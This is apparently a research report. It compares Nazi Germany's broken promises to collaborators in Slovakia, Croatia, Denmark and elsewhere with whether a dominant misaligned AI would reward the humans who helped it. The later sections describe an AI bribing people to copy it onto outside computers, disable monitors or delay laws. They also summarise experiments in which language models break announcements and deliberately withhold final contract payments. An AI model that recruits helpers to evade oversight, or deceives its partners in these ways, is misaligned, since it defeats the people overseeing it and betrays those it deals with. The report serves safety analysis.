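Harsh demands also reduced the voluntary help that Germany could expect in later years, but that loss matters less to a ruler who cares mainly about the present. In the earlier numerical example, the strong party broke its promise once future help was worth too little to it. Hitler could have reasoned this way without expecting defeat. If he thought the next campaign would decide the war, he had reason to put everything into it, because he would not need French goodwill after a victory and could not use it after a defeat.

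French help also became harder to obtain. In 1940 the hope of a good place in a German-led Europe was enough to keep Boisanger paying. By 1943 fewer people in France believed that such a Europe would exist, so promises about it persuaded fewer of them. Germany would have had to offer something immediate, such as food, money or the release of prisoners, and by then it had less to spare. It relied on force instead, which led many young men to join the resistance rather than go to Germany. This left Sauckel with fewer workers to conscript and meant that German troops had to guard more railways.

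## Which explanation fits which case

The deferral and racial planning explanations both predict that Germany would deny Ukrainian nationalists a state and Quisling a peace treaty, so those refusals cannot show which is right. A useful test needs a case where one explanation predicts a different outcome from the others.

If Hitler was putting off commitments until victory, we would expect him to have refused everyone a treaty about their country's future during the war, whatever their race or usefulness. If racial plans determined how Germany treated collaborators, we would expect two peoples to have fared alike when its planners intended the same fate for them, even if one was far more useful.

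If rivalry was decisive, a collaborator's fortunes should have risen and fallen with those of his German patron. Quisling's did so only in part. He got his clearest promise of independence in September 1943, eight months after his patron Raeder resigned.

If Germany put the war economy first, it should have kept local governments wherever they supplied goods and maintained order more cheaply than German officials could, and removed them when they stopped doing so. It should also have offered them the most where direct rule was most expensive.

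Slovakia, Croatia and Denmark are the best tests because Germany conceded something substantial to each of them.

### Slovakia: a treaty for 25 years

According to Tönsmeyer's *Die Bedeutung der Slowakei für das Deutsche Reich in den Jahren 1939-1945*, Hitler originally meant to give Slovakia to Hungary in return for help in destroying Czechoslovakia. The German General Staff preferred to leave it with the Czechs, and leaders of the local German minority wanted the Reich to annex at least the west. Ernst Woermann, a senior Foreign Office official, thought Slovak independence would suit Germany best. It had the advantage of making Czechoslovakia seem to have fallen apart by itself.

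According to the Nation's Memory Institute's *The Slovak State's Establishment*, Hitler pressed Tiso in Berlin on 13 March 1939 to declare independence, but Tiso refused to do so on the spot and insisted that the parliament in Bratislava do it. The deputies voted for it unanimously the next day.

Findbuch.at's *Die Slowakei* prints all five articles of the treaty that followed. Germany promised to protect Slovakia's political independence and territorial integrity for 25 years. In exchange, the German army could build and garrison installations in a strip of western Slovakia, and the Slovak government would organize its army and conduct its foreign policy in close agreement with Germany. A confidential protocol, without which Ribbentrop would not have signed the treaty, gave Germany access to Slovak minerals, timber and crops and control over industry, finance and transport.

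Germany failed to keep its promise about Slovak territory almost immediately. On 23 March, the day Ribbentrop signed the agreement, Hungarian troops attacked eastern Slovakia. Germany let Hungary keep about 1,050 square kilometres, with 40,000 inhabitants. Tönsmeyer writes that Germany had reserved the right to decide what to do if Hungary or Poland attacked, but the five published articles contain no such exception, so Germany breached the agreement as published.

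Six months later Slovak troops joined the invasion of Poland, and Germany let Slovakia take back border districts it had lost to Poland. On 21 October Hitler told the Slovak envoy that Slovakia's conduct had established the Slovak state for good. This is one of the few cases in which a small partner got something it wanted after serving Germany.

Until the summer of 1940 Germany also had a reason to treat the Slovaks fairly well in public. Hans Bernard, the German envoy in Bratislava, called Slovakia Germany's "calling card". Slovakia was meant to show the other states along the Danube, whose food Germany needed, that they could accept German patronage without losing their sovereignty. In June 1940, with France beaten, Bernard wrote that Germany could withdraw the card. He explained that Slovakia belonged to Germany's living space and that only German wishes counted there.

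Ribbentrop acted on this view at Salzburg on 28 July. He told Tiso to dismiss Ferdinand Ďurčanský, a minister who had tried to run a more independent foreign policy, and to promote two pro-German radicals, Vojtech Tuka and Alexander Mach. Tiso resisted until Ribbentrop threatened to bring in Hitler, according to the Nation's Memory Institute's *Salzburg Conference*. Germany then sent advisers to Slovak offices. The adviser on Jewish affairs, Dieter Wisliceny, arrived in August. Slovakia deported about 58,000 Jews between March and October 1942.

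Slovakia could have lost more at Salzburg. The Nazi Party leadership wanted to bring it closer to the status of the Czech Protectorate, and German business circles wanted a customs and currency union. The Foreign Office argued for replacing ministers and leaving the treaty alone, and it won. This supports the rivalry explanation, since a weaker Foreign Office might have lost. But the Foreign Office's argument also rested on how Romania and Bulgaria, whose representatives were in Germany for talks at the time, would react.

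The radicals soon lost their advantage. In January 1941 members of the Hlinka Guard, the party militia, apparently planned a coup against Tiso. *Slovakia's Internal Policy and the Third Reich, August 1940–February 1941* (Jelínek 1971) cites evidence that the German envoy Manfred von Killinger was behind it, but this evidence comes from German security reports written three years later, because no documents from January 1941 have turned up. The coup never took place, and Tiso's moderates recovered during 1941. Germany was about to attack the Soviet Union and wanted Slovakia quiet, so the less Nazi faction suited it better.

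Germany gained a lot from the arrangement. German owners' share of the capital in Slovak joint-stock companies rose from 4 percent in 1938 to almost 52 percent in 1942. Slovakia also delivered goods on credit, and Germany paid no interest. By the end of July 1944, Germany owed Slovakia about 574 million marks, twice the Slovak state's annual spending.

| Country | German trade debt per inhabitant (marks) |
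|---|---|
| Slovakia | 193 |
| Hungary | 71 |
| Romania | 52 |
| Bulgaria | 12 |

Tönsmeyer takes these figures from Johann Kaiser's 1969 study of German policy towards Slovakia. They support the war-economy explanation, because Slovakia was easier to pressure than the other three and gave Germany far more credit per head.

The racial explanation does not fit the Slovak case easily. Slovakia lay outside the area of the General Plan East, which helps to explain why the Nazis could tolerate a Slovak state. But the SS had separate plans that, after victory, would Germanize some Slovaks, deport or kill the others, and settle Germans on the land. Szabó (2025), in *Anti-Modernism and Anti-Urbanism as Ideological Foundations of Urban Exhibitions of Slovak Culture*, adds that the Nazis did not openly promote the aim of Germanizing "suitable" Slovaks.

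These SS schemes resembled Hitler's plan for the Czechs. Yet in March 1939 the Slovaks got a treaty between states, while Hitler's decree made the Czech lands part of the Reich and gave Germany control of their foreign affairs, as the German law journal's *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1939) records. The schemes may have come later and did not bind Hitler, but they did not stop Germany from supporting a Slovak state for five years. German propagandists found it useful that the Slovaks were Slavs, because Slovak troops in Russia made the war look like a campaign against Bolshevism alone.

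Deferral helps explain how Germany handled Slovakia's claim to southern districts with about 860,000 inhabitants, which Germany and Italy had awarded to Hungary in 1938. It explains little about how Slovakia got its earlier treaty, since Germany was still at peace. Slovak ministers sent two divisions to the Soviet Union partly to strengthen the claim. The German high command had at first wanted as few allied troops as possible, to avoid limiting its options too early. Germany never gave Slovakia the districts.

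### Croatia: a state made in a hurry

Hitler had no plan for a Croatian state in early 1941. He courted the Yugoslav government until late March, according to Moll's *Jugoslawen beim Führer*. Yugoslavia joined the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan on 25 March. Two days later officers in Belgrade overthrew the government that had signed, and Hitler decided to destroy the country.

The Axis first offered a Croatian state to the Croatian Peasant Party, by far the largest Croatian party. Its leaders declined, according to the USC Shoah Foundation, and the Ustaša took the opportunity. German troops entered Zagreb on 10 April, and Slavko Kvaternik, a retired officer and Ustaša member, proclaimed independence the same day. Pavelić was still in Italy. He took power on the 15th and asked by telegram for recognition, which Germany and Italy granted immediately, as *The Status of Croatia under International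 Law* recounts.

Germany recognized the new state of Croatia within days, while it was at war with Britain and about to attack the Soviet Union. This counts heavily against the strict form of the deferral argument, since Hitler evidently did not object to wartime commitments as such. Recognizing Croatia helped break up Yugoslavia, and he gave up nothing he wanted to keep.

Rivalry among German offices explains little here, because Pavelić's main sponsor was Mussolini. According to *The NDH Diplomacy* (the NDH was the new Croatian state), Pavelić had again promised Dalmatia to Italy just before the invasion. In this account, Hitler's strategy was to let the Italians make enemies of the Croats by annexing the coast while he encouraged Pavelić to terrorize the Serbs. Pavelić gained some freedom by playing Rome and Berlin against each other.

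The racial explanation also gives no clear prediction for Croatia. German planners had not marked it for large-scale settlement, so its existence neither helped nor hindered their plans.

In 1941 the war economy was a good reason to accept Pavelić. Germany needed its divisions in the East, and a local government could police the country, run the railways and send bauxite and workers to Germany. Pavelić's government organized mass terror through new laws, courts, police and camps, and Zdravkovic (2024) argues that these are evidence that it worked as a state.

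The same terror soon made Croatia a burden for Germany. Serbs fled to the partisans and to royalist bands, and Germany had to send troops to fight them and protect its mines and railways. German generals complained about the Ustaša, and some wanted Pavelić removed, but Hitler kept him until the end of the war. If Hitler had cared only about reducing this burden, he should have looked for a replacement by 1942 or 1943.

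### Denmark: the same pledge as Norway

Denmark and Norway come close to a controlled comparison. Nazi leaders classed both peoples as Germanic and meant to absorb both. On the morning of 9 April 1940, Germany gave both governments the same assurance about territory and independence. In the Norwegian version, in Harvard Law School's collection, Germany also said that its troops did not come as enemies and that it did not intend to use occupied places as bases against Britain unless Britain and France forced it to. Two years later Norway had a Reichskommissar and a fascist premier, while Denmark still had its king, its parliament and a coalition of democratic parties. Nazi racial plans for the two peoples cannot explain this difference.

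Norway fought the German invasion, and its king and ministers escaped to London, so Germany had no lawful government to deal with in Oslo. The Danish government stopped fighting after a few hours and stayed in the country. Germany wanted Denmark mainly as a route to Norway, and could use its airfields and railways at once.

A Danish government remained in place for over three years under the occupation because both sides preferred it to direct German rule. Danish farmers sold Germany large amounts of butter, bacon and beef, and Denmark's central bank advanced the money to pay them. Danish police kept order and arrested Communists. Germany needed only a small civilian staff to supervise all this, and the German Foreign Office could cite Denmark to neutral countries as evidence that German occupation was bearable. For the Danes, the main threat was that Hitler would impose a ruler like Josef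 Terboven, the Reich commissioner in occupied Norway.

In Denmark, as in France, Berlin was little inclined to turn to extremists while the established elites kept order. EHNE describes the same pattern for Europe in general. The Danish Nazi leader, Frits Clausen, waited for office but never got it. Mlakar, in *Ideological Basis of Collaboration in Europe During World War II*, also cites Denmark as a country where Germany passed over the local fascists for politicians with more support.

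Germany began breaking its pledge long before August 1943. On the morning of the invasion, the German minister in Copenhagen told the Danes that Germany would not interfere with their internal government, but by the summer of 1941 Germany was demanding the arrest of Danish citizens. The clearest breach came in the autumn of 1942. King Christian X had answered a long birthday telegram from Hitler with a few words of thanks, which Hitler took as an insult. He recalled his envoy, Cécil von Renthe-Fink, and demanded a more compliant government. In November, Erik Scavenius, the foreign minister, who favoured working with Germany, became prime minister. The new German army commander, Hermann von Hanneken, later said that Hitler had told him Denmark was to become a German province.

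Werner Best, the SS lawyer who replaced Renthe-Fink, apparently came to take a harder line. He soon concluded that the existing arrangement served Germany better and allowed the election of March 1943. After the Danish Nazis did poorly, Best largely gave up on them.

An example with invented figures shows why the arrangement could be stable and then end quickly. Suppose Denmark under its own government delivers goods worth 10 a year to Germany and costs 1 to supervise, for a net gain of 9. Under direct rule, Germany could take 11, but troops and officials would cost 4, leaving 7, so Germany keeps the Danish government. If sabotage and strikes then cut deliveries to 9 and raise the cost of supervision to 3, the net gain falls to 6, and Germany does better with direct rule.

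Mussolini fell in July 1943, many Danes expected Germany to lose, and sabotage increased. In August strikes spread from Odense and Esbjerg to other towns. Best still wanted to save the arrangement, but Hitler overruled him and ordered an ultimatum, which the Danish government rejected on 28 August. The next day German troops disarmed the Danish army, and Danish sailors scuttled much of the navy.

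The Danish ministers could have stayed in office by meeting the German demands, but they refused. Accepting would have meant executing Danish saboteurs for a power that was losing the war. Their voters had also turned against further concessions, and the ministers cared about their standing with the Allies.

Germany did not fully replace the Danish government even then. The permanent heads of the ministries went on running the country, and farmers went on exporting. Germany therefore lost little economically, which suggests it had needed Danish civil servants more than ministers. But it did lose Danish help with policing. When Germany tried to deport Denmark's Jews that October, more than 7,000 escaped to Sweden, many with help from Danish officials. In September 1944 the Germans arrested the Danish police and sent about 2,000 of them to concentration camps.

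### The cases compared

The table adds the cases from earlier sections. "No forecast" means that the explanation does not lead one to expect any particular treatment.

| Case | Deferral | Racial plans | Rivalry | War economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | No forecast: the treaty came before the war | Fails: a state, despite SS schemes to Germanize the country | Succeeds: the Foreign Office defeated the Party in 1940 | Succeeds: high yield at low cost |
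| Croatia | Fails: recognition in mid-war | No forecast: not marked for settlement | Fails: the main sponsor was Italian | Succeeds in 1941; fails once Pavelić became costly |
| Denmark | Fails: a wartime pledge of independence | Fails: "Germanic" but self-governing until 1943 | Fails: Best could not save the government | Succeeds |
| Norway (Quisling) | Succeeds: no treaty | Succeeds: no sovereignty | Succeeds on the delay before 1942; fails on the treaty | Fails: Quisling's government provoked unrest |
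| Netherlands (Mussert) | Succeeds: no decision before victory | Succeeds: no Dutch state | Fails: no government even while Schmidt backed him | Succeeds: civil servants delivered without him |
| Vichy France | Succeeds: no peace treaty | No forecast outside the annexed regions | Fails: German offices agreed on the Paris Protocols, but Hitler made no concessions | Succeeds: high payments at low cost |
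| Czech lands | No forecast: the promise came before the war | Succeeds: autonomy as a façade | No forecast | Succeeds: factories kept running |
| Lithuania and Ukraine | Succeeds: no commitment | Succeeds: no state on land meant for Germans | Succeeds: Rosenberg was a weak advocate | Fails: costly direct rule, no concessions |
| Russia (Vlasov) | Succeeds: no commitment about Russia's future | Succeeds: no Russian state | Succeeds: a committee once Himmler backed him | Succeeds: Hitler preferred workers to an army |

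Counting each explanation's successes would be misleading. In the last six rows, Germany refused the main political request or made its promise meaningless, so always predicting refusal would be right in six of the nine cases. Deferral and racial planning do well in the table largely because both usually imply refusal. The three exceptions are more informative, and the war-economy explanation accounts for them best.

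The plan to settle Germans on the land explains German policy in the occupied East much better than the needs of the war economy do. Direct rule took more resources there than anywhere else, because of the distances and the partisans, and a promise of self-government might have reduced the amount needed. Yet Hitler rejected even Rosenberg's limited proposals for self-government in the Baltic countries.

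Quisling's case is the other bad fit. Germany had nothing material to gain by making him premier in February 1942. His party had few supporters, and the teachers' revolt soon followed his appointment. Hitler had political reasons to favour him, including gratitude for his help in 1940.

### Does leverage explain the rest?

Leverage explains much of the variation in how much freedom governments had from day to day. Danish ministers could resign, and Tiso could keep a country quiet behind the German front. Quisling and Mussert had no such leverage, because their countries' civil services would have kept working without them. Leverage also changed over time. Slovakia lost some in the summer of 1940, when victory over France let Germany put more open pressure on the Danube states, and regained some before the invasion of the Soviet Union.

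Leverage explains much less about final status. In 1940 France had a fleet, an empire and a government that Germany needed, but it got no peace treaty. Slovakia had less to bargain with and already had a treaty. The two cases differ in how much Germany would have had to give up. A treaty with France would have fixed what Germany could take from it, whereas the Slovak treaty gave Germany bases and control of the economy in return for recognizing a state that could not easily defy it.

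In the earlier formula, leverage raises *s* − *f*, the part of a partner's service that force cannot obtain. This can get Germany to keep a promise when *C*, what it gives up by doing so, is small. In Ukraine the local population could withhold a great deal, as the partisan war showed, but *C* was large because Hitler would have had to give up land he had gone to war for.

### Aim, timing, machinery and resources

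The explanations mostly address different questions, so several can be true of the same country. Racial and territorial plans limited what Germany would ultimately accept. Deferral concerns when Hitler would tell anyone about those limits. Rivalry concerns how offices made, delayed and obstructed smaller promises, and the war economy shaped how Germany treated a country in the meantime. Hitler meant to absorb the Netherlands, for example, but he put Mussert off until victory, let the SS and Schmidt quarrel over him, and relied on Dutch officials to deliver food and machinery.

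In western Europe, the explanation that Hitler was still undecided competes with the explanation that he was hiding a decision. Mlakar holds that the Nazis had no final plans for the West and avoided political collaboration because it implied partnership and future obligations. Yet he also reports an intention to reduce France to roughly its borders of 1500. Hitler's private remarks about small states and Hanneken's comments about Denmark suggest that Hitler was fairly sure those countries should not remain sovereign but had only a vague idea of what would replace them.

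By 1943, racial planning and the war economy were pushing German policy in the East in opposite directions. Hitler gave way on arming Balts and Ukrainians but not on letting them govern themselves. On statehood, he put the plan for settlement ahead of the needs of the war economy.

Rivalry among German officials is the least convincing as a separate cause of broken promises. It was decisive in episodes such as Quisling's long wait for office, and it may have protected Slovakia from something worse in 1940. But in Denmark, Hitler took only a few days to overrule Best, the senior German civilian, who favoured keeping the Danish government.

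### The victory that never came

Most of the rewards that collaborators hoped for were due after a German victory. Because Germany lost, we cannot know whether Hitler would have given Quisling an independent Norway or let Slovakia survive for the full 25 years of its treaty, until March 1964.

Plans are a poor guide to what Germany intended, because different German offices had different ones. In 1943 the Foreign Office drafted a plan for a confederation of sovereign states. According to Mlakar, the central SS office in Berlin produced a scheme the next year with a German Reich at the centre, two rings of neighbouring peoples around it and a European passport. For Slovakia, the SS considered deportation and murder, while Hans Ludin, the German envoy from 1941, would have allowed the Slovaks cultural and national autonomy under German political, military and economic leadership. At a meeting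 of European fascists in Vienna in December 1944, Degrelle asked the Nazi leaders to say "what we're fighting for and not only what we're fighting against", but got no answer.

The moments when Germany thought it had nearly won are better evidence. After defeating France, it tightened its control of Slovakia, and in October 1940 Hitler decided to end the Czechs' existence as a nation. In July 1941, when he expected the Soviet Union to collapse, he claimed the Baltic region, talked of annexing Finland, and ignored Vichy's request for a new relationship. In each case, Germany became less willing to share power as it needed its partners less.

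Germany did reward some partners after its victories. Slovakia got Polish border districts after the defeat of Poland, and Bulgaria occupied much of Macedonia and Thrace after the defeat of Yugoslavia and Greece. In both cases the land belonged to a defeated enemy and Germany did not want it for itself. A victorious Germany might therefore have rewarded some partners with land taken from others. It would also have needed administrators and police for a whole continent, and the Danes or the French could have refused to provide them. Mussert and Quisling had less reason for hope, because each wanted Germany to give up control of a country it meant to keep.

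## Would a dominant AI keep its promises? Arguments and experiments

Collaborators in occupied Europe had to judge promises that Germany would have to keep only once it no longer needed their help. People might one day have to judge similar promises from a misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims differ from those its makers intended. If the AI could not take control by itself, it might offer people money, office or protection in return for copying it onto outside computers, disabling a monitor or delaying a law. Their help might make the AI dominant, so that humans could no longer overrule or punish it, and most of the reward would be due only after that.

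Some people might help the AI without being promised anything, because they agreed with its aims or had grown attached to it as a companion. Anyone who helped for a reward would need a reason to expect the AI to provide it.

### The case that it would not pay

The most detailed argument that such an AI would not pay appears in If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It considers a bargain with humanity as a whole. People let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than they are, and in exchange it gives them a share of the universe's resources. The argument has four premises:

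1. An AI will probably not value keeping promises for its own sake.
2. Once it is superintelligent, nobody can punish it for breaking its word, so it has no practical reason to pay.
3. Even if an AI could bind itself, people could not tell a binding promise from an empty one.
4. A weaker AI that makes a promise sincerely cannot bind the more capable system it later becomes.

All four apply to a private bargain with a few helpers too, though paying a few people would cost the AI far less.

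The case for the first premise starts from why humans keep promises. The benefits of a good reputation come only in the distant future, and natural selection could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake. As a result, people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. Developers train AIs by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its results. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process would produce the same general dislike of cheating.

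They add that a sense of honour has often failed to stop people from breaking promises to weaker parties. European powers broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. In eighteenth-century Bengal, the East India Company backed the commander Mir Jafar as ruler and soon ruled the region itself. But they acknowledge that many rulers rewarded even foreign supporters generously.

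The comparison with evolution is less convincing for a language model than for an AI that starts from nothing, because the model learns from the writing of people who mostly think promises should be kept. The If Anyone Builds It companion accepts that a weaker AI might keep deals, especially if developers had trained it to talk like an honourable human. But it predicts that the habit would fail in a superintelligence, much as most adults do not feel bound by what they promised at the age of four. Nobody can yet test this prediction.

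The second premise is a simple version of the commitment problem. In a repeated game, a player who cheats can expect retaliation, except in the last round. A party that grows strong enough to ignore retaliation is in the same position as a player in the last round.

The third premise would be a problem even if the AI meant what it said. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one nothing, so buying makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80 percent. A dishonest seller who notices that the buyer cannot tell a working car from a broken one offers a broken one, so the chance falls when the buyer is easiest to fool. A potential collaborator would be in the same position, but would be giving his service instead of money.

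Two advanced AIs might avoid the problem by reading each other's code. In 2014 Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, described a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if they meet only once and can't punish each other later. Humans cannot use this method, because they cannot read a young AI well enough to work out what it will do as a superintelligence. Better tools for inspecting models would help them do this, but the collaborator has to decide before the system that would reward him exists.

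### Trade, law and bargaining

In an online debate, one participant suggested that AIs seeking control might well reward people who sided with them. Matthew Barnett, who has argued for giving AIs more legal freedom, replied that if AIs can make such promises credibly, they can also trade with people in ordinary ways. They could sell their labour, own property and gain influence lawfully, and people could retire rich while their share of power shrank.

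A critic answered that an AI content with this arrangement and an AI planning a takeover would look much alike early on, when people could still stop a takeover. An AI that kept its small promises while human institutions could coerce it would give little evidence of what it would do once they no longer could.

Barnett's argument is more convincing about how AIs might gain power than about what a dominant AI would do with it. Contract law binds a company because a court can seize its assets. If many AIs relied on the same property law to deal with each other, they would have a reason to preserve it, and human owners might benefit. A single AI with no rivals would not have that reason.

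In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to AIs with roughly human-level power. If humans have a 50 percent chance of winning everything and war destroys 20 percent of it, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total to them, so the AIs must offer at least that much to avoid war.

Goldstein thinks both sides would find such a settlement hard to trust, because the power of AIs may grow quickly and in jumps. Developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may speed up AI development. Some concessions would also shift power, since accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI and winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it.

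By the same arithmetic, an AI would need to offer humans less and less as it approached dominance. If the humans' chance of winning fell to 5 percent, fighting would be worth only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 to them, and at zero it would be worth nothing. Goldstein leaves vastly stronger AIs out of the analysis, on the grounds that bargaining models no more apply to them than to people who step on anthills. Goldstein's proposals include capping AI capabilities, which would keep the two sides close enough in power for a bargain to matter.

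### Human norms in a model trained on human text

Most writing on deals with AIs concerns promises that humans make to AIs, rather than the reverse. A company would promise a possibly misaligned AI a reward for revealing its aims or doing honest safety work. Because an AI cannot sue, the company would give the money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. People would check the AI's conduct later, with better tools, before releasing most of the payment. Supporters of these deals think the main obstacle is making the human promise credible.

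Few of these safeguards would protect a human collaborator. Courts and trustees might make a company keep its promise to an AI that had done its part, but a dominant AI could ignore them. A collaborator could ask for payment in advance, which requires less trust, but the AI could take the money back once it was dominant.

Other arguments in this literature do carry over. One is that an AI may care much less about its last share of resources than about its first. If so, a dominant AI could keep a few thousand people in comfort and still achieve its goals almost as fully. It would still need a reason to do this, and training might provide one.

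One simple model of deals separates an AI's habits from its calculations, giving the probability that it cooperates as 1/(1 + e^−(Λ + βΔ)). Λ is how strongly the AI is influenced by norms it absorbed from human text and later training, Δ is how much cooperating advances its goals, and β is how strongly it pursues those goals. The model describes an AI deciding how to treat humans who have promised it something. If the AI is instead deciding whether to pay a collaborator, Δ is negative because paying uses up resources. The figures below are invented.

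| Pull of norms (Λ) | Strength of goal pursuit (β) | Cost of paying (−Δ) | Chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 12% |
| 3 | 5 | 0.1 | 92% |
| 0 | 5 | 0.1 | 38% |

An AI that pursues its goals hard can still keep a promise that requires little sacrifice if norms have some influence on it. Without that influence, it is always more likely to break such a promise than keep it, however small the sacrifice. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect predict that the influence of norms would not survive in a superintelligence, at least not in a form that helped anyone. Experiments on current models give some idea of how strong that influence is today.

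### Promises in games

In 2022 Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate alliances and then secretly write their orders. Cicero needed special training on human games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues had general-purpose language models play without such training.

In one experiment, researchers tracked the promises that four models made while playing France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises and another checked them against the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 percent, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. The models mostly kept promises that required little of them. They broke 10 to 30 percent of their promises to stay neutral, but 60 to 78 percent of their promises to join an attack or support another power's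 units.

Some of these breaches were probably mistakes. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a breach, and 6 to 14 percent of orders in their tests were invalid. Diplomacy players also expect some betrayal, so a model that plays well should break some promises.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models without letting them negotiate. They told each model what it had supposedly announced in a one-off game and what the other players had announced, then asked for its real move. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

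That average overstates betrayal, because many of the departures hurt nobody. When a model could gain at the group's expense by breaking its word, it did so 38.4 percent of the time on average. In one game, each player has five tokens and can put some into a common pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. GPT-5 broke its announcement in 83 percent of these scenarios, about the same rate as if it had always contributed nothing, whatever it had announced. Qwen3-30B never broke its announcement in this game.

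The experimenters told the models to maximize their payout, and the models had not chosen the promises. Most models' written reasoning seldom acknowledged that they were breaking a promise. They may not have interpreted the announcements as commitments.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let models write their own announcements. Five copies of the same model played ten rounds together. In each round, every copy wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its move. How often the copies broke their announcements depended heavily on the game.

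| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 61.9%, when one player must bear a cost for all |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 96.7%, when diners split a bill equally |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when players fish a shared lake | 98.6%, when a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half attend |

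In the games with the most breaches, over 90 percent of the breaches already appeared in the model's private plan. But the planning prompt had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Some broken announcements were harmless. Llama often announced an expensive dish and then ordered a cheap one, which saved everyone money.

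Repetition made some models more truthful. In the common-pool game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round but 10 percent or fewer by the last rounds. When they split a restaurant bill with each other, both usually announced at first that they would order cheaply and then ordered the expensive dish. By the fourth round, they still ordered the expensive dish but had become honest by announcing it instead of promising to order cheaply.

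Llama did poorly because it behaved as if the other agents' announcements were commitments. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62.

Training on human text does not reliably reproduce human habits of cooperation either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares eleven models with people in a repeated common-pool game. Eight models contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none did by the last. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, whereas seven of the models ended up contributing more. That is friendlier than human behaviour, but the difference makes it harder to use human promise-keeping to predict what a model will do.

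### Withholding the last payment

A collaborator serves first and is rewarded later. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement with a simulated catering contract, in which payments and deliveries alternate over eleven weeks. They gave Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol 180 ready-made contracts. In the main test, each model's partner was a program that kept its side of the contract for as long as the model did.

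The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer. It complied in 83 percent of turns but typically withheld the final payment once it had received all the goods. It earned about 366 on average, about 6 percent more than the 344 earned by a customer that kept the contract. In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then deliberately stopped. Both models behaved as the last-round argument predicts.

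Breaches stayed common even when a careful supplier could have fulfilled the contract 95 percent of the time, so the difficulty of the contracts does not explain them. In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, Sajja and colleagues classed 93.6 percent of the customers' breaches as deliberate.

The experimenters told the models simply to maximize their payoff, so the models may have broken contracts because they took that to be the task. When the experimenters forbade them to break the contract first, or gave them institutional incentives such as the prospect of dealing with the same partner again, breach rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. These low rates should not reassure a collaborator much, because nobody could make a dominant AI follow such a rule, and it might not expect to need the same helper again.

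Researchers are also testing firmer ways to bind AIs. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which models write their own contracts, ranging from ordinary language to computer code. Code can enforce an agreement automatically, but only while neither side controls the computer running the code.

### Tests on models that people can still switch off

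No experiment has put a model in the position of a dominant AI. The models played for points and may have recognized the games as tests. Even a perfect record in such tests would be weak evidence, because a misaligned AI that wanted people's trust would also keep its promises while people could retrain it or switch it off.

The breaches are somewhat more informative. In many of these games, whatever norms the models had absorbed from human text were too weak to outweigh a plain instruction to maximize a payoff. Developers might be able to strengthen those norms, but they could not check in advance whether a system would still follow them once it no longer had to obey its developers.

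Experiments with the game Diplomacy come closest to showing how a model behaves as it gains power. As the models captured more territory, all except Claude Opus 4 increasingly rated the other players as enemies. But these ratings don't measure whether the models broke promises, and even the strongest player still had rivals who could combine against it.

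## What each explanation implies about a dominant AI's promises

Each explanation for Germany's conduct corresponds to a property that an AI might have. The writers on AI cited below do not discuss occupied Europe, so the parallels with Germany are this report's own inferences, as are any conclusions about AI not attributed to a named author.

| Explanation for Germany's conduct | Matching property of an AI | What would defeat the inference |
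|---|---|---|
| Deferral | It needs human help only until it is dominant | Payment in advance, or a lasting need for help |
| Racial plans | Its final aims conflict with what helpers want | Aims that a reward hardly affects, and some reason to pay it |
| Rivalry | One copy or version makes promises that others would have to keep | Copies that treat each other's promises as their own |
| War economy | It can replace human work with machines | Work that machines cannot do and force cannot extract |

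### What a comparison with Germany can support

The main argument for using history is that a commitment problem depends on power and payoffs, whether or not the promiser is human. Nobody has observed a dominant AI, but historians can compare what Hitler told Quisling with what he told Goebbels. Comparing the German cases with each other also helps separate one cause from another. Denmark and Norway, for example, received the same pledge on the same morning but fared differently.

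One objection is that choosing Nazi Germany prejudges the answer. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that many rulers paid their foreign supporters well, and someone who studied those rulers might expect more of an AI. Germany also lost, so nobody saw how it would have treated helpers it had stopped needing. Goldstein adds that people formed their expectations of peace in a world where power grew slowly. Human enemies have often limited their wars by recognizing the same boundaries, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, but an AI may have no territory or civilians of its own.

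The comparison between Nazi Germany and a dominant AI is most reliable for conclusions that depend only on what each side can gain or withhold. We can learn little from it about an AI's character, and we can't use it to estimate the probability that an AI would keep its promises.

### Rewards due after victory

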